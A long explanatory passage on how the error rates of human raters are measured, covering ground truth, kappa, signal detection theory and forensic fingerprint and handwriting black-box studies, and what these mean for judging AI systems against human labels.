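# Measuring the error rates of human raters, and what they mean for judging AI against human judgement

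## What counts as an error by a human rater?

A human rater is a person who labels items, scores them or states a preference between them. Raters decide whether two fingerprints came from the same finger, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a post breaks a website's rules. AI developers score chatbots by having raters judge whether answers are correct, safe or better than other answers. Language models, known as automated judges, now do some of this rating, but researchers usually check them against human raters. Both methods therefore rely on human judgement, so it matters how often human raters are wrong.

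Suppose two physicians use the same written criterion to grade a chatbot's reply to a patient's question. One marks the criterion "met" and the other marks it "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases from a large medical AI evaluation in which physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them, even though the typical case had only two physicians grading it. A split means that one of the two made a mistake only if the question has a right answer, and if that answer comes from somewhere other than the two physicians.

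### Where the right answer comes from

Sometimes researchers know the right answer before any rater sees the item. If they photograph one person twice and ask raters whether the photographs show the same person, they know the answer because they took the photographs. An answer that researchers know independently of the rater they are testing is called ground truth. Forensic scientists can build similar tests from fingerprints whose source they recorded at the start. In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, reviewed the methods that crime laboratories use to compare fingerprints, hairs and bullets. It insisted on tests with known answers, and repeated in a later addendum that the only way to validate a method that rests on human judgement is to measure how often examiners get the right answer.

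In other cases a later fact shows whether the rater was wrong. Two fingerprint experts testified that a thumbprint left by the man who shot a Boston police officer belonged to Stephan Cowans. He spent more than five years in prison before DNA tests on several pieces of evidence excluded him, as PCAST recounts. The DNA result did not depend on anyone's reading of the thumbprint, so it could show that both experts were wrong. But later facts tend to emerge for an unrepresentative selection of items, such as contested convictions, and a handful of exposed mistakes shows that errors happen, not how often. Estimating an error rate requires later facts for a representative sample of the items.

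Often there is neither a known origin nor a later fact to check a rating against, so researchers rely on the opinion of experts or on their own. *PEDANTS* (2024), a study of how to check short machine-written answers, had two raters mark each of 6,626 answers. They disagreed on 801, or 12.1%, and the researchers reviewed those answers by hand and picked the better judgement. This is a sensible way to get a usable label, but the label is not ground truth, because the researchers are raters too. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* makes the same point about "golden data", the trusted answers companies use to check their raters. The best available golden data often comes from experts, who also make mistakes and face ambiguous items.

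Some questions have no right answer, such as how funny a joke is or how beautiful a song is. This can be true even of questions that sound factual. The blog gives the example of whether a photograph of a Lego figure holding a Lego guitar is a picture of a guitar, and suggests that if experts disagree, the concept may be at fault. Deciding what to compare an AI system with when raters legitimately disagree is a separate problem.

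Measuring a rater's error rate in the strict sense requires a right answer, established by the item's known origin or by a later fact. Comparing a rater with expert consensus measures how often the rater departs from it. That rate is useful, but it counts the rater as wrong on every item where the rater was right and the experts were not. For items with no right answer, only disagreement can be measured.

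Evaluations attach a reference label (the label that counts as correct) to every item, and the label looks the same whatever its basis, so it is easy to mistake one situation for another. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for language models, came with an answer key. The research company FutureHouse compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature and concluded that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and put the figure at 18%. Both figures come from reviewers who can also make mistakes, so neither is ground truth about the answer key.

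Instructions also affect what counts as an error, because they can make an answer right simply by stipulating it. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), raters found and classified mistakes in computer-written reports of sports matches. The guidelines classed a wrong day of the week as a "Name" error. Some raters classed it as a "Word" error, and the researchers overruled them. Those raters had spotted the false statement and broken only a classification rule. Where guidelines leave a case open, it may be impossible to say whether a rater has made even that kind of error. The guidelines for *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test in which language models answer riddles from many cultures, did not specify whether a valid answer that differs from the expected one should simply count as correct. Two raters could therefore score such an answer differently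 even if they agree completely about the riddle.

### Counting the errors

Where ground truth exists, a rater can make two kinds of error, and it is useful to count them separately. In a hypothetical test, a rater reads 1,000 chatbot answers and flags those that contain a false statement. Researchers built the test so that they know 200 answers do. The rater can miss some of those 200 or wrongly flag some of the other 800.

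| | Rater flags the answer | Rater passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a false statement | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Contains none | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means that the answer contains a false statement. The standard measures all come from this table:

- The false negative rate is the share of truly positive items that the rater calls negative: 50 / 200 = 25%. One minus this rate is the sensitivity, 75%.
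- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative items that the rater calls positive: 40 / 800 = 5%. One minus this rate is the specificity, 95%.
- The prevalence is the share of items that are truly positive: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.

The rater made 90 mistakes in 1,000, so the error rate could also be given as 9%. But this figure depends on the mix of items. If the same rater, with the same sensitivity and specificity, judged a batch in which half the answers contained a false statement, the overall error rate would rise to 15%. If only 2% of the answers did, it would fall to 5.4%, but fewer than a quarter of the rater's flags would be right (15 out of 64), because almost all the answers would be clean and the rater would wrongly flag 5% of them.

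The two separate rates also do not fully describe a rater's skill. A rater who demands more evidence before flagging an answer (a stricter criterion) can lower their false positive rate and raise their false negative rate without getting better or worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart discriminability.

### Consistency and correctness

Most studies that use raters have no ground truth, so they report how consistent the raters were instead of any of these rates. PCAST distinguishes two forms of consistency. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result on the same material again, and reproducible if different examiners get the same result as each other. Accuracy is a third requirement, and neither form of consistency guarantees it. PCAST uses "reliability" for all three together, whereas statisticians generally use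 the word for consistency alone. A "highly reliable" set of ratings in a statistical report may therefore be consistently wrong, like the readings of a bathroom scale that is always five pounds too heavy.

Suppose five raters all believe that antibiotics cure the common cold, and a chatbot correctly tells a user that antibiotics do not. All five raters mark the answer "incorrect", and would do so again next week. Their labels are perfectly repeatable and reproducible, but all of them are wrong. Adding a sixth rater with the same belief would only make the result seem more certain.

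Something close to this happened in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). Raters had to decide which categories of harm applied to a conversation, and more than one category could apply. The researchers looked at all 91 conversations on which the majority of the human raters and the majority of three language models came to different conclusions about the user's intent. One systematic cause was that raters had treated the task as a choice of a single category. They would file a conversation under "Financial Harm", say, and fail to consider whether it also met the definition of "Non-Violent Crime". A majority vote is no protection against this, since the majority shared the misreading. (The researchers' own reading of the definitions decided who was wrong, and they examined only cases where people and models differed, so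 a mistake common to both would have escaped them.)

Researchers nevertheless commonly treat agreement among raters as sufficient reason to use them as the standard. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that explains policies to students. Three raters scored whether each of its answers rested on the source documents. They were unanimous on 89.7% of the items, and the paper concluded that the human consensus was a stable reference for testing an automated judge. The consensus can fairly be called stable, but the figure cannot show that it was right, since Cowans' two fingerprint experts were also unanimous and were wrong.

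When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half the rate at which they disagree. In the *PEDANTS* data, the disagreement rate was 12.1%, so at least 6% of the individual labels were wrong, assuming each answer really was either correct or incorrect. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on errors, because when both raters make the same mistake, it counts as an agreement.

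### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high just by chance. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives the example of two people who label pictures without looking at them, each rolling a die and calling a picture a guitar only when they roll a six. They would agree 72% of the time.

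The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. His statistic, kappa, measures how far the raters' agreement exceeds the agreement one would expect by chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

To get the chance term, one multiplies the shares of items that the two raters put in each category, then adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

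Two raters might agree on 90 of 100 items in each of two batches. In the first batch, each rater marks 50 items "correct" and 50 "incorrect". In the second, each marks 90 "correct" and 10 "incorrect".

| | Balanced labels | 90% of labels in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 45 | 5 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
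| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The raters disagree equally often in both batches, yet kappa falls by almost half. The effect can be larger in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, but kept the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

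Statisticians often call this the kappa paradox, and researchers tend to explain the low value away. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a study of whether language models' written reasoning can be trusted, had two raters check its test questions for ambiguity. They agreed on 393 of 400 labels, and kappa was only 0.453. The researchers attributed this to the extreme imbalance between the classes and reported a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, of 0.982. Their explanation is reasonable, but a low kappa is not always just an artefact. At least one examiner failed eight of the 60 dogs' eyes, and both failed only one of the eight. Nearly all their agreement was about healthy eyes. The kappa of 0.18 is a better guide than the 88% agreement to whether these examiners could recognise a bad eye.

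Kappa is not a substitute for an error rate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes the paradox of high agreement with low kappa to the way prevalence interacts with the raters' sensitivity and specificity. Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% and make mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of items at any prevalence, but their kappa will be 0.81 if half the items are truly positive, 0.61 if a tenth are, and 0.25 if one in fifty is. The kappas in *CulturalRiddles*, which range from 0.59 for Ukrainian riddles to 1.00 for Luganda ones, therefore don't show that the Ukrainian raters were more careless. The paper left out two communities because the models had given too few correct answers there.

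### Whose errors, and on which items

An error rate describes particular raters judging particular items under particular conditions. PCAST asks for tests under conditions like those of the intended use, and notes that the false positive rate for fingerprints may depend on the print's quality. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench physicians' labels, while most of the variation was specific to the case. The odds that physicians disagreed more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. These figures measure disagreement, not error, but they suggest that "physicians err 10% of the time" would mean little without a description of what the physicians were judging.

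Sometimes the choice of rater matters more. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the outcomes of the same 90 items, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.17. The paper concludes that nobody should quote a system's score on this task, such as "answered 39%", without naming the rater.

That advice applies wherever human ratings are the standard for AI, because a system's measured accuracy is then its rate of agreement with particular people. *CulturalRiddles* calls its two automated judges lenient on the strongest models because both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that human raters had rejected. Calling the judges lenient assumes that the human raters were right, and they may well have been, but the comparison alone can't show that.

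*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) tested language models on statements about the minimum wage that human raters had already labelled. GPT-4o disagreed with the raters on 31 statements and o3-mini on 35. When the researchers reread these statements, they decided that the raters had been wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 disagreements (41.9%) and 10 of o3-mini's 35 (28.6%). By that judgement, GPT-4o lost marks for 13 correct answers and would have scored higher if it had repeated the raters' mistakes. The researchers did not reread the statements on which the models and the raters agreed, and could only guess that shared mistakes were rare.

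## How is a rater's error rate measured when the right answers are known?

Researchers who know the right answers can measure a rater's error rate by giving the rater many items and counting the mistakes. To test how well someone can tell whether two photographs show the same face, they might assemble 100 matching pairs and 100 non-matching pairs, shuffle them, and show them one at a time. The rater answers "same" or "different" for each pair. The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of matching pairs that the rater calls "same", and the false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of non-matching pairs that the rater calls "same".

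The test needs both items whose right answer is yes and items whose right answer is no. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a person who studies 25 faces and later says "yes, I saw this one" to all 25. That person may have an excellent memory, or may remember nothing and say yes to every face. The test can distinguish these possibilities only if it also includes new faces. Wixted calls testing with one kind of item "surprisingly common".

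The random order stops the rater from predicting the next answer. The rater should also not know how many pairs match. A rater who knows that half of them do can keep a tally, and may start answering "different" after a long run of "same". If the rater believes that matches are rare, they will want more evidence before answering "same". Telling the rater after each trial whether the answer was right would also reveal the proportion of matches.

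### Evidence and criterion

Both counts depend on how well the rater can tell the pairs apart and how readily the rater says "same". Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study how people and machines detect faint signals, and David Green and John Swets set it out in a classic 1966 textbook.

According to the theory, each item gives the rater an impression of a certain strength, which for the photographs is how alike the two faces look. Matching pairs look more alike on average, but the impression varies with the lighting, the expressions and random activity in the rater's nervous system. The impressions from matching pairs therefore form one bell curve, and those from non-matching pairs form another that is lower on the scale and overlaps the first. The rater sets a criterion on the scale and answers "same" whenever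 the impression exceeds it. Mistakes happen because some non-matching pairs look more alike than some matching ones. Wixted points out that a rater who answers "same" to a non-matching pair is not guessing, because the two faces really did look alike to them.

The hit rate is the share of the upper curve that lies above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the lower curve that does. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for working back from these two rates to the rater's ability and criterion:

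d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Four fifths lies below 0.84, so z(0.8) is 0.84, and z(0.2) is −0.84. The discriminability, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. A rater with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative if the rater leans towards "same" and positive if towards "different".

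Terms and conventions vary between papers. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which can be confusing because the hit rate is also called sensitivity. Some papers leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, and Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* measures c from the peak of the lower curve.

A rater with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of 0. The table shows what happens if the same rater moves the criterion.

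| | Neutral criterion | Lax criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 93% | 58% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 42% | 7% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| c | 0 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correct if half the pairs match | 80% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Correct if 2% of the pairs match | 80% | 58.7% | 92.3% |

On the balanced test, the lax criterion raises the error rate from 20% to 24.5%, although the rater is no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. If only 2% of the pairs match, the strict criterion gives a far lower error rate than the other two, again with no difference in ability.

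A rater can reach a very low error rate while missing almost all the matches. Landy derives the best criterion for a given mix of items and for how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the best criterion lies ln(negatives / positives) / d′ above the midpoint. For the rater in the table, with 2% of pairs matching, that is ln(49) / 1.68, or about 2.3. A rater who put the criterion there would miss 93% of the matches but be wrong on only 1.9% of pairs. Answering "different" every time would give an error rate of 2%.

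In practice, misses and false alarms are seldom equally serious. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, weapons are rare, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one could be disastrous, which favours a lax one. The theory doesn't specify how serious a miss is, so where to set the criterion is partly a decision for whoever uses the ratings.

Separating a rater's ability from their criterion also helps in deciding how to improve ratings. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of radiologists, who sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, as the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted in 1949. Researchers later found that this was partly because the radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a lax criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. More training in reading X-rays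 would not have removed the disagreement caused by different criteria.

The method also works for text. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* applies it to people judging whether sentences are acceptable. In its toy example, a person accepts 20 of 25 acceptable sentences and 10 of 25 unacceptable ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of −0.29, a mild leaning towards accepting.

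### Choosing between two items

Researchers can reduce the effect of the criterion by using a forced-choice task, in which they show the rater a matching pair and a non-matching pair of faces together and ask which pair matches. The rater only has to decide which pair looks more alike, and doesn't need to decide how alike two faces must look to count as the same.

The rater is right whenever the matching pair gives the stronger impression. On average it is stronger by d′. The two impressions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. This gives:

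proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For a d′ of 1.68, the proportion correct is Φ(1.19), or 88%. The same rater gets 80% right when judging pairs one at a time with a neutral criterion. Error rates of 12% on one test and 20% on another may therefore reflect the same ability measured in two formats.

A rater making a forced choice can still favour the item on the left or the one that comes first. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed 17 earlier experiments in which the two items appeared one after the other. They found little evidence that the method is unbiased, though psychologists had long described it that way. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) also found strong and widespread order effects in published data.

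Favouring one side lowers the score. If the rater with a d′ of 1.68 favours the left-hand pair, they might be right 95% of the time when the match is on the left and 75% of the time when it is on the right, for an overall score of about 85% instead of 88%. Researchers can catch this by putting the match on each side equally often and scoring the two cases separately. The √2 in the formula is less certain. Yeshurun and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results did not fit the standard account of how forced-choice and yes-or-no performance are related.

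### Testing the model's assumptions

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are normal (the standard bell shape) and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes-or-no answers can't test either assumption. Such answers yield only a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and some combination of d′ and c fits any such pair exactly. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption.

If the two curves are not equally wide, d′ depends on the rater's criterion. Suppose the curve for matching pairs is a quarter wider than the other, and its peak is two of the narrower curve's standard deviations higher. With a lax criterion, a rater might get 94.5% hits and 50% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.6. With a strict criterion, the same rater might get 65.5% hits and 6.7% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.9. The rater would seem to have improved just by becoming more cautious.

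Researchers can check this with a rating scale. The rater answers on a scale from, say, 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same") instead of just saying "same" or "different". The researchers first count only a 6 as "same" and work out the hit and false alarm rates. They then count both 5 and 6 as "same" and work out the rates again, and so on down the scale. Six possible answers give five pairs of rates, as if the rater had taken the test five times, with a different criterion each time.

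Plotting the hit rates against the false alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the researchers convert both rates with z before plotting, normal curves produce a straight line. The slope of that line is the width of the lower curve divided by the width of the upper one, so a slope of 1 supports the assumption of equal width. In the example above, the slope would be 0.8.

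When the slope is clearly not 1, researchers can report the area under the original ROC curve instead of d′. The area runs from 0.5 for a rater who can't tell the items apart to 1 for one who always can, and it doesn't depend on where the rater put the criterion. It equals the proportion of forced-choice trials the rater would get right, provided the rater doesn't favour either position. In the example, the area is about 0.89.

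The shape of the ROC curve can also be evidence against signal detection theory as a whole. Some psychologists think a rater's evidence is all or nothing (the rater either recognises a face or doesn't, and guesses in the second case). Such theories can predict straight ROC lines where signal detection theory predicts curves, and Wixted notes that many debates about signal detection theory have centred on this difference. A rater's criterion may also shift during a block of trials, as it did in experiments Landy cites. This adds variation to the answers, so the rater's measured d′ will be lower than it should be.

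### Lapses and internal noise

Raters sometimes make mistakes that have nothing to do with the evidence, because they looked away, pressed the wrong key or forgot the question. *Psychophysical measurements in children*, a review of perception tests, explains that researchers can't identify these lapses from the answers alone. Researchers can see the effect of lapses on easy items, where an attentive rater would always be right. A rater who lapses on 5% of trials and guesses between two answers on those trials will get half of them right on average, so their expected score can't exceed 97.5%.

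Researchers mix in catch trials, which are so easy that any mistake is probably a lapse of attention. In *Psychophysics with children*, each participant had 16 catch trials, and most made no mistakes on them. About half of all lapses end in a lucky guess, so a participant who made one mistake had an estimated lapse rate of 12.5%, twice the observed error rate of 1 in 16.

Lapses matter most to claims of very low error rates. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes a lapse rate of 2% for its observers. At that rate, even an observer with perfect discrimination would give a wrong answer on 1% of trials, which is ten times an error rate of 0.1%.

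The remaining mistakes may be random or systematic. A rater might answer differently from one day to the next on a borderline pair of photographs, or might be misled by a similar haircut every time. To tell these apart, researchers present the same trials twice, which is called the double-pass method. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, observers worked through blocks of 50 trials, and the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a new order. The items are identical on both passes, so a changed answer must come from variation within the observer, called internal noise.

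A second pass over the same items shows how many of a rater's mistakes recur. Suppose a rater is wrong on 20% of items on each pass and gives the same answer both times on 90% of them. The rater got the other 10% right once and wrong once, half of them in each order. So the rater got 5% of all items wrong only on the first pass and 15% wrong on both, which means three quarters of the first-pass mistakes recurred. If the mistakes had fallen at random, with every item equally hard, the rater would have got only 4% of items wrong twice and given the same answer both times on 68%. Averaging a rater's repeated answers reduces random mistakes but not recurring ones.

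The perception studies also fit a signal detection model to the proportion of correct answers and the proportion of repeated answers, to estimate the size of the internal noise relative to the variation between the items. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* cites an estimate that this method is precise to within 10–20%, depending on the number of trials and observers.

The method can also separate noise from a consistent bias. In *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, people heard pairs of voice recordings and chose between them. The researchers measured how often listeners repeated their choice when a pair was played again, and how often they chose the first recording. They used these rates to estimate the listeners' internal noise and their preference for one position. Neither rate requires a right answer, so this part of the method would work for opinions too.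 If the material is more memorable than a voice or a pattern, raters may recall their earlier answer and repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is.

Internal noise also limits how closely any model can match a rater. In *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, five observers judged 1,000 images twice, and their agreement with themselves served as the upper bound for the models. That bound is slightly too low. *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* shows that if a person repeats their own answers on a share x of forced-choice trials, the best possible model will match them on a share between x and (1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, that is between 80% and 89%. A model can match the person more often than they match themselves because it can always give their more usual answer, while they sometimes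 stray from it.

### How many trials are enough?

A measured error rate is an estimate from a sample. If a rater's true hit rate is 80%, the number of hits in 100 trials will vary by chance from test to test. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent trials is √(p(1 − p) / n), and a rough 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For 80 hits out of 100, it runs from 72% to 88%. Estimates of d′ are uncertain too. With 100 items of each kind, the estimate of 1.68 has an interval from about 1.3 to 2.1. Halving the width of either interval takes four times as many trials.

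The rough interval fails when the rater makes no mistakes, because the formula gives a standard error of zero even though some uncertainty remains. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit very close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. A rater with a perfect record on 100 items may still have an error rate of up to about 3%. The 16 catch trials are too few for this shortcut, but the exact calculation shows that a participant who made no mistakes on them could still have been lapsing on a third of trials.

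By the same rule, supporting a claimed error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. At half a minute per item, that is 25 hours of work. If the claim concerns the false positive rate, all 3,000 items must be truly negative, so a test with equal numbers of positive and negative items would need 6,000 in total. If the rater makes one error, the test needs roughly 4,700 negative items. A rater whose true error rate is 0.05%, half the claimed figure, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error, so even raters who are better than claimed will often fail to show it this way.

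Pooling raters makes it easier to collect that many trials, but the result is an average for the group. Thirty people who judge 100 items each supply 3,000 trials, yet one careless person could make most of the mistakes. In that case the trials are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

3/n is an upper limit on the error rate, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper limit to be conservative can backfire when the number feeds into later calculations. They recommend stating what was already known about the rate and combining that with the data. Someone with no particular view of the rate still has to choose how to express that. After 100 trials without an error, two common ways give average estimates of 1% and 0.5%, both well below the 3% upper limit.

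A perfect score also causes a problem for d′, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by counting half an error. 25 hits out of 25 then become a hit rate of 98%, with a z of 2.05, while 250 out of 250 become 99.8%, with a z of 2.88. Both raters were perfect, so the difference in z comes entirely from the length of the test. When there are many perfect scores, Wixted advises fixing the experiment, which may be too easy or too short, before correcting the numbers.

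## What have tests of expert examiners found?

Forensic examiners decide whether two marks have the same source. They might compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print, or a bullet from a victim with one that police fired from a seized gun. In 2004 the FBI wrongly arrested an American, Brandon Mayfield, after examiners mistakenly matched his fingerprint to one connected with the Madrid train bombings. An FBI committee then recommended "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners pairs with known answers and score their conclusions without considering how they reached them. These studies are the most thorough attempts so far to measure human error on a discrimination task.

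Black-box studies are the tests with known answers that PCAST called for in 2016. According to Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, the council required several independent studies to show that a method is accurate, repeatable and reproducible. It said that independent researchers should oversee the studies and that examiners should not know the answers. It also said that the sets should be "open", meaning that some marks have no match in the set, so an examiner can't find the answer by elimination.

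The National District Attorneys Association objected, suggesting that methods based on experience rather than science don't need such studies. The council replied that it was unclear how else anyone could test them. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for US judges, recounts this exchange and adds that having a second examiner check the first would mostly measure consistency, not accuracy.

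### Error rates for fingerprints

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes the first large study, which was run for the FBI and the non-profit organisation Noblis. Each of 169 fingerprint examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had a latent print, the kind left on a touched object, and a reference print made under controlled conditions. The researchers knew which finger had made each print. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent ones.

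The examiner first decided whether the latent print was clear enough to use, and marked it "no value" if it was not. Otherwise the examiner compared the two prints and chose identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or "inconclusive".

Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.3%. Five examiners made the six errors, and each error was on a different pair. On five of those pairs, a large majority of examiners correctly ruled out a match, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught those errors.

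False negatives were far more common than false positives. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared, and 85% of them did so at least once, although 65% said they knew of no such mistake since their training. In 13 of the 450 false exclusions, they had rated the comparison very easy or obvious. According to the study, examiners regard a false identification as worse than a false exclusion, which would encourage them to be strict about declaring a match.

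The 0.1% false positive rate is for the group as a whole. The study was too small to measure any one examiner's rate, because each examiner saw an average of only 33 non-matching pairs. An examiner who made no false identifications on 33 pairs could still have a true rate of up to 9%.

The 0.1% is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners wrongly declared to be matches. Of the declared matches, 0.2% were wrong, a figure that depends on the mix of matching and non-matching pairs. The National Institute of Justice (2022), in *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, mistakenly explains the 0.1% as meaning that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match.

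A newer study shows how much the mix of matching and non-matching pairs matters. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test that used prints from the FBI's current, larger database. The 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses, wrongly identifying 0.2% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly excluding 4.2% of the matching ones. The researchers had worried that a larger database would turn up more deceptive lookalikes, but they found no evidence that false identifications had increased. However, four fifths of the pairs were non-matching, compared with about a third in 2011. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) lists 2,830 responses for matching pairs and 11,394 for non-matching ones. From those counts, about 1% of the declared matches were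 wrong, several times the share in 2011, even though the false positive rates in the two tests were similar.

One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2022 test. That person must have wrongly identified more than a tenth of the non-matching pairs they saw, while the rate for everyone else was around 0.1% or lower. The average of 0.2% therefore describes neither that person nor the other examiners. In *Accuracy, reproducibility, and repeatability of forensic footwear examiner decisions*, which tested shoe print comparisons, the false positive rate was also 0.2%, and a single participant again made most of the errors. A study's result can change greatly depending on whether such a person takes part.

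### Do examiners repeat their mistakes?

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a retest of 72 examiners from the first fingerprint test. About seven months after that test, each examiner judged 25 of the same pairs of prints again, without being told that they had seen them before. Examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

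The retest deliberately included 226 pairs that the examiners had wrongly excluded the first time. They wrongly excluded 68 of them again, or 30%. They called 97 inconclusive, correctly identified 47 and judged the latent print to be of no value in 14. Of 792 other matching pairs, which they had not wrongly excluded before, they wrongly excluded 24, or 3%. Examiners were thus about ten times as likely to wrongly exclude a matching pair if they had done so before, but most of the original errors did not recur.

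The researchers estimate that a different examiner would repeat one of these false exclusions 19% of the time. Having a colleague check an exclusion is therefore better than having the same examiner check it months later. But if different examiners' mistakes were unrelated, the figure would be no more than about 9%, the rate at which these examiners wrongly excluded matching pairs overall. Examiners tend to get the same pairs wrong, so a second opinion adds less assurance than it otherwise would.

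No examiner repeated a false identification, but the researchers could retest only four of these errors. Even if examiners repeated half of all such errors, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no repeats in four.

Handwriting examiners were less consistent. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, asked 86 examiners whether the same person had written two sets of samples. Examiners chose from five answers: "written by the known writer", "probably written", "no conclusion", "probably not written" and "not written". They repeated 620 comparisons in total, usually with about 70 others in between so that they would be less likely to recognise them. They gave the same answer 68% of the time, and an answer within one step of their first 92% of the time.

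Handwriting examiners used a five-step scale and fingerprint examiners chose among three answers, so the handwriting examiners had more ways to change their minds. The figures therefore don't show that fingerprint examiners are more consistent. The 92% is also lenient, because it counts a change from "probably written" to "no conclusion" as near agreement, although the examiner has gone from having an opinion to having none.

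The handwriting examiners also differed in making false matches at a higher rate than false exclusions. When different people had written the samples, the examiners definitely attributed them to the same writer 3.1% of the time, or 7.9% if "probably" answers are included. When the same person had written the samples, they definitely attributed them to different writers 1.1% of the time, or 3.2% with "probably" answers. One person's handwriting varies with their mood, their pen and what they are writing, so a difference between two samples is weak evidence that different people wrote them.

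### Is "inconclusive" an error?

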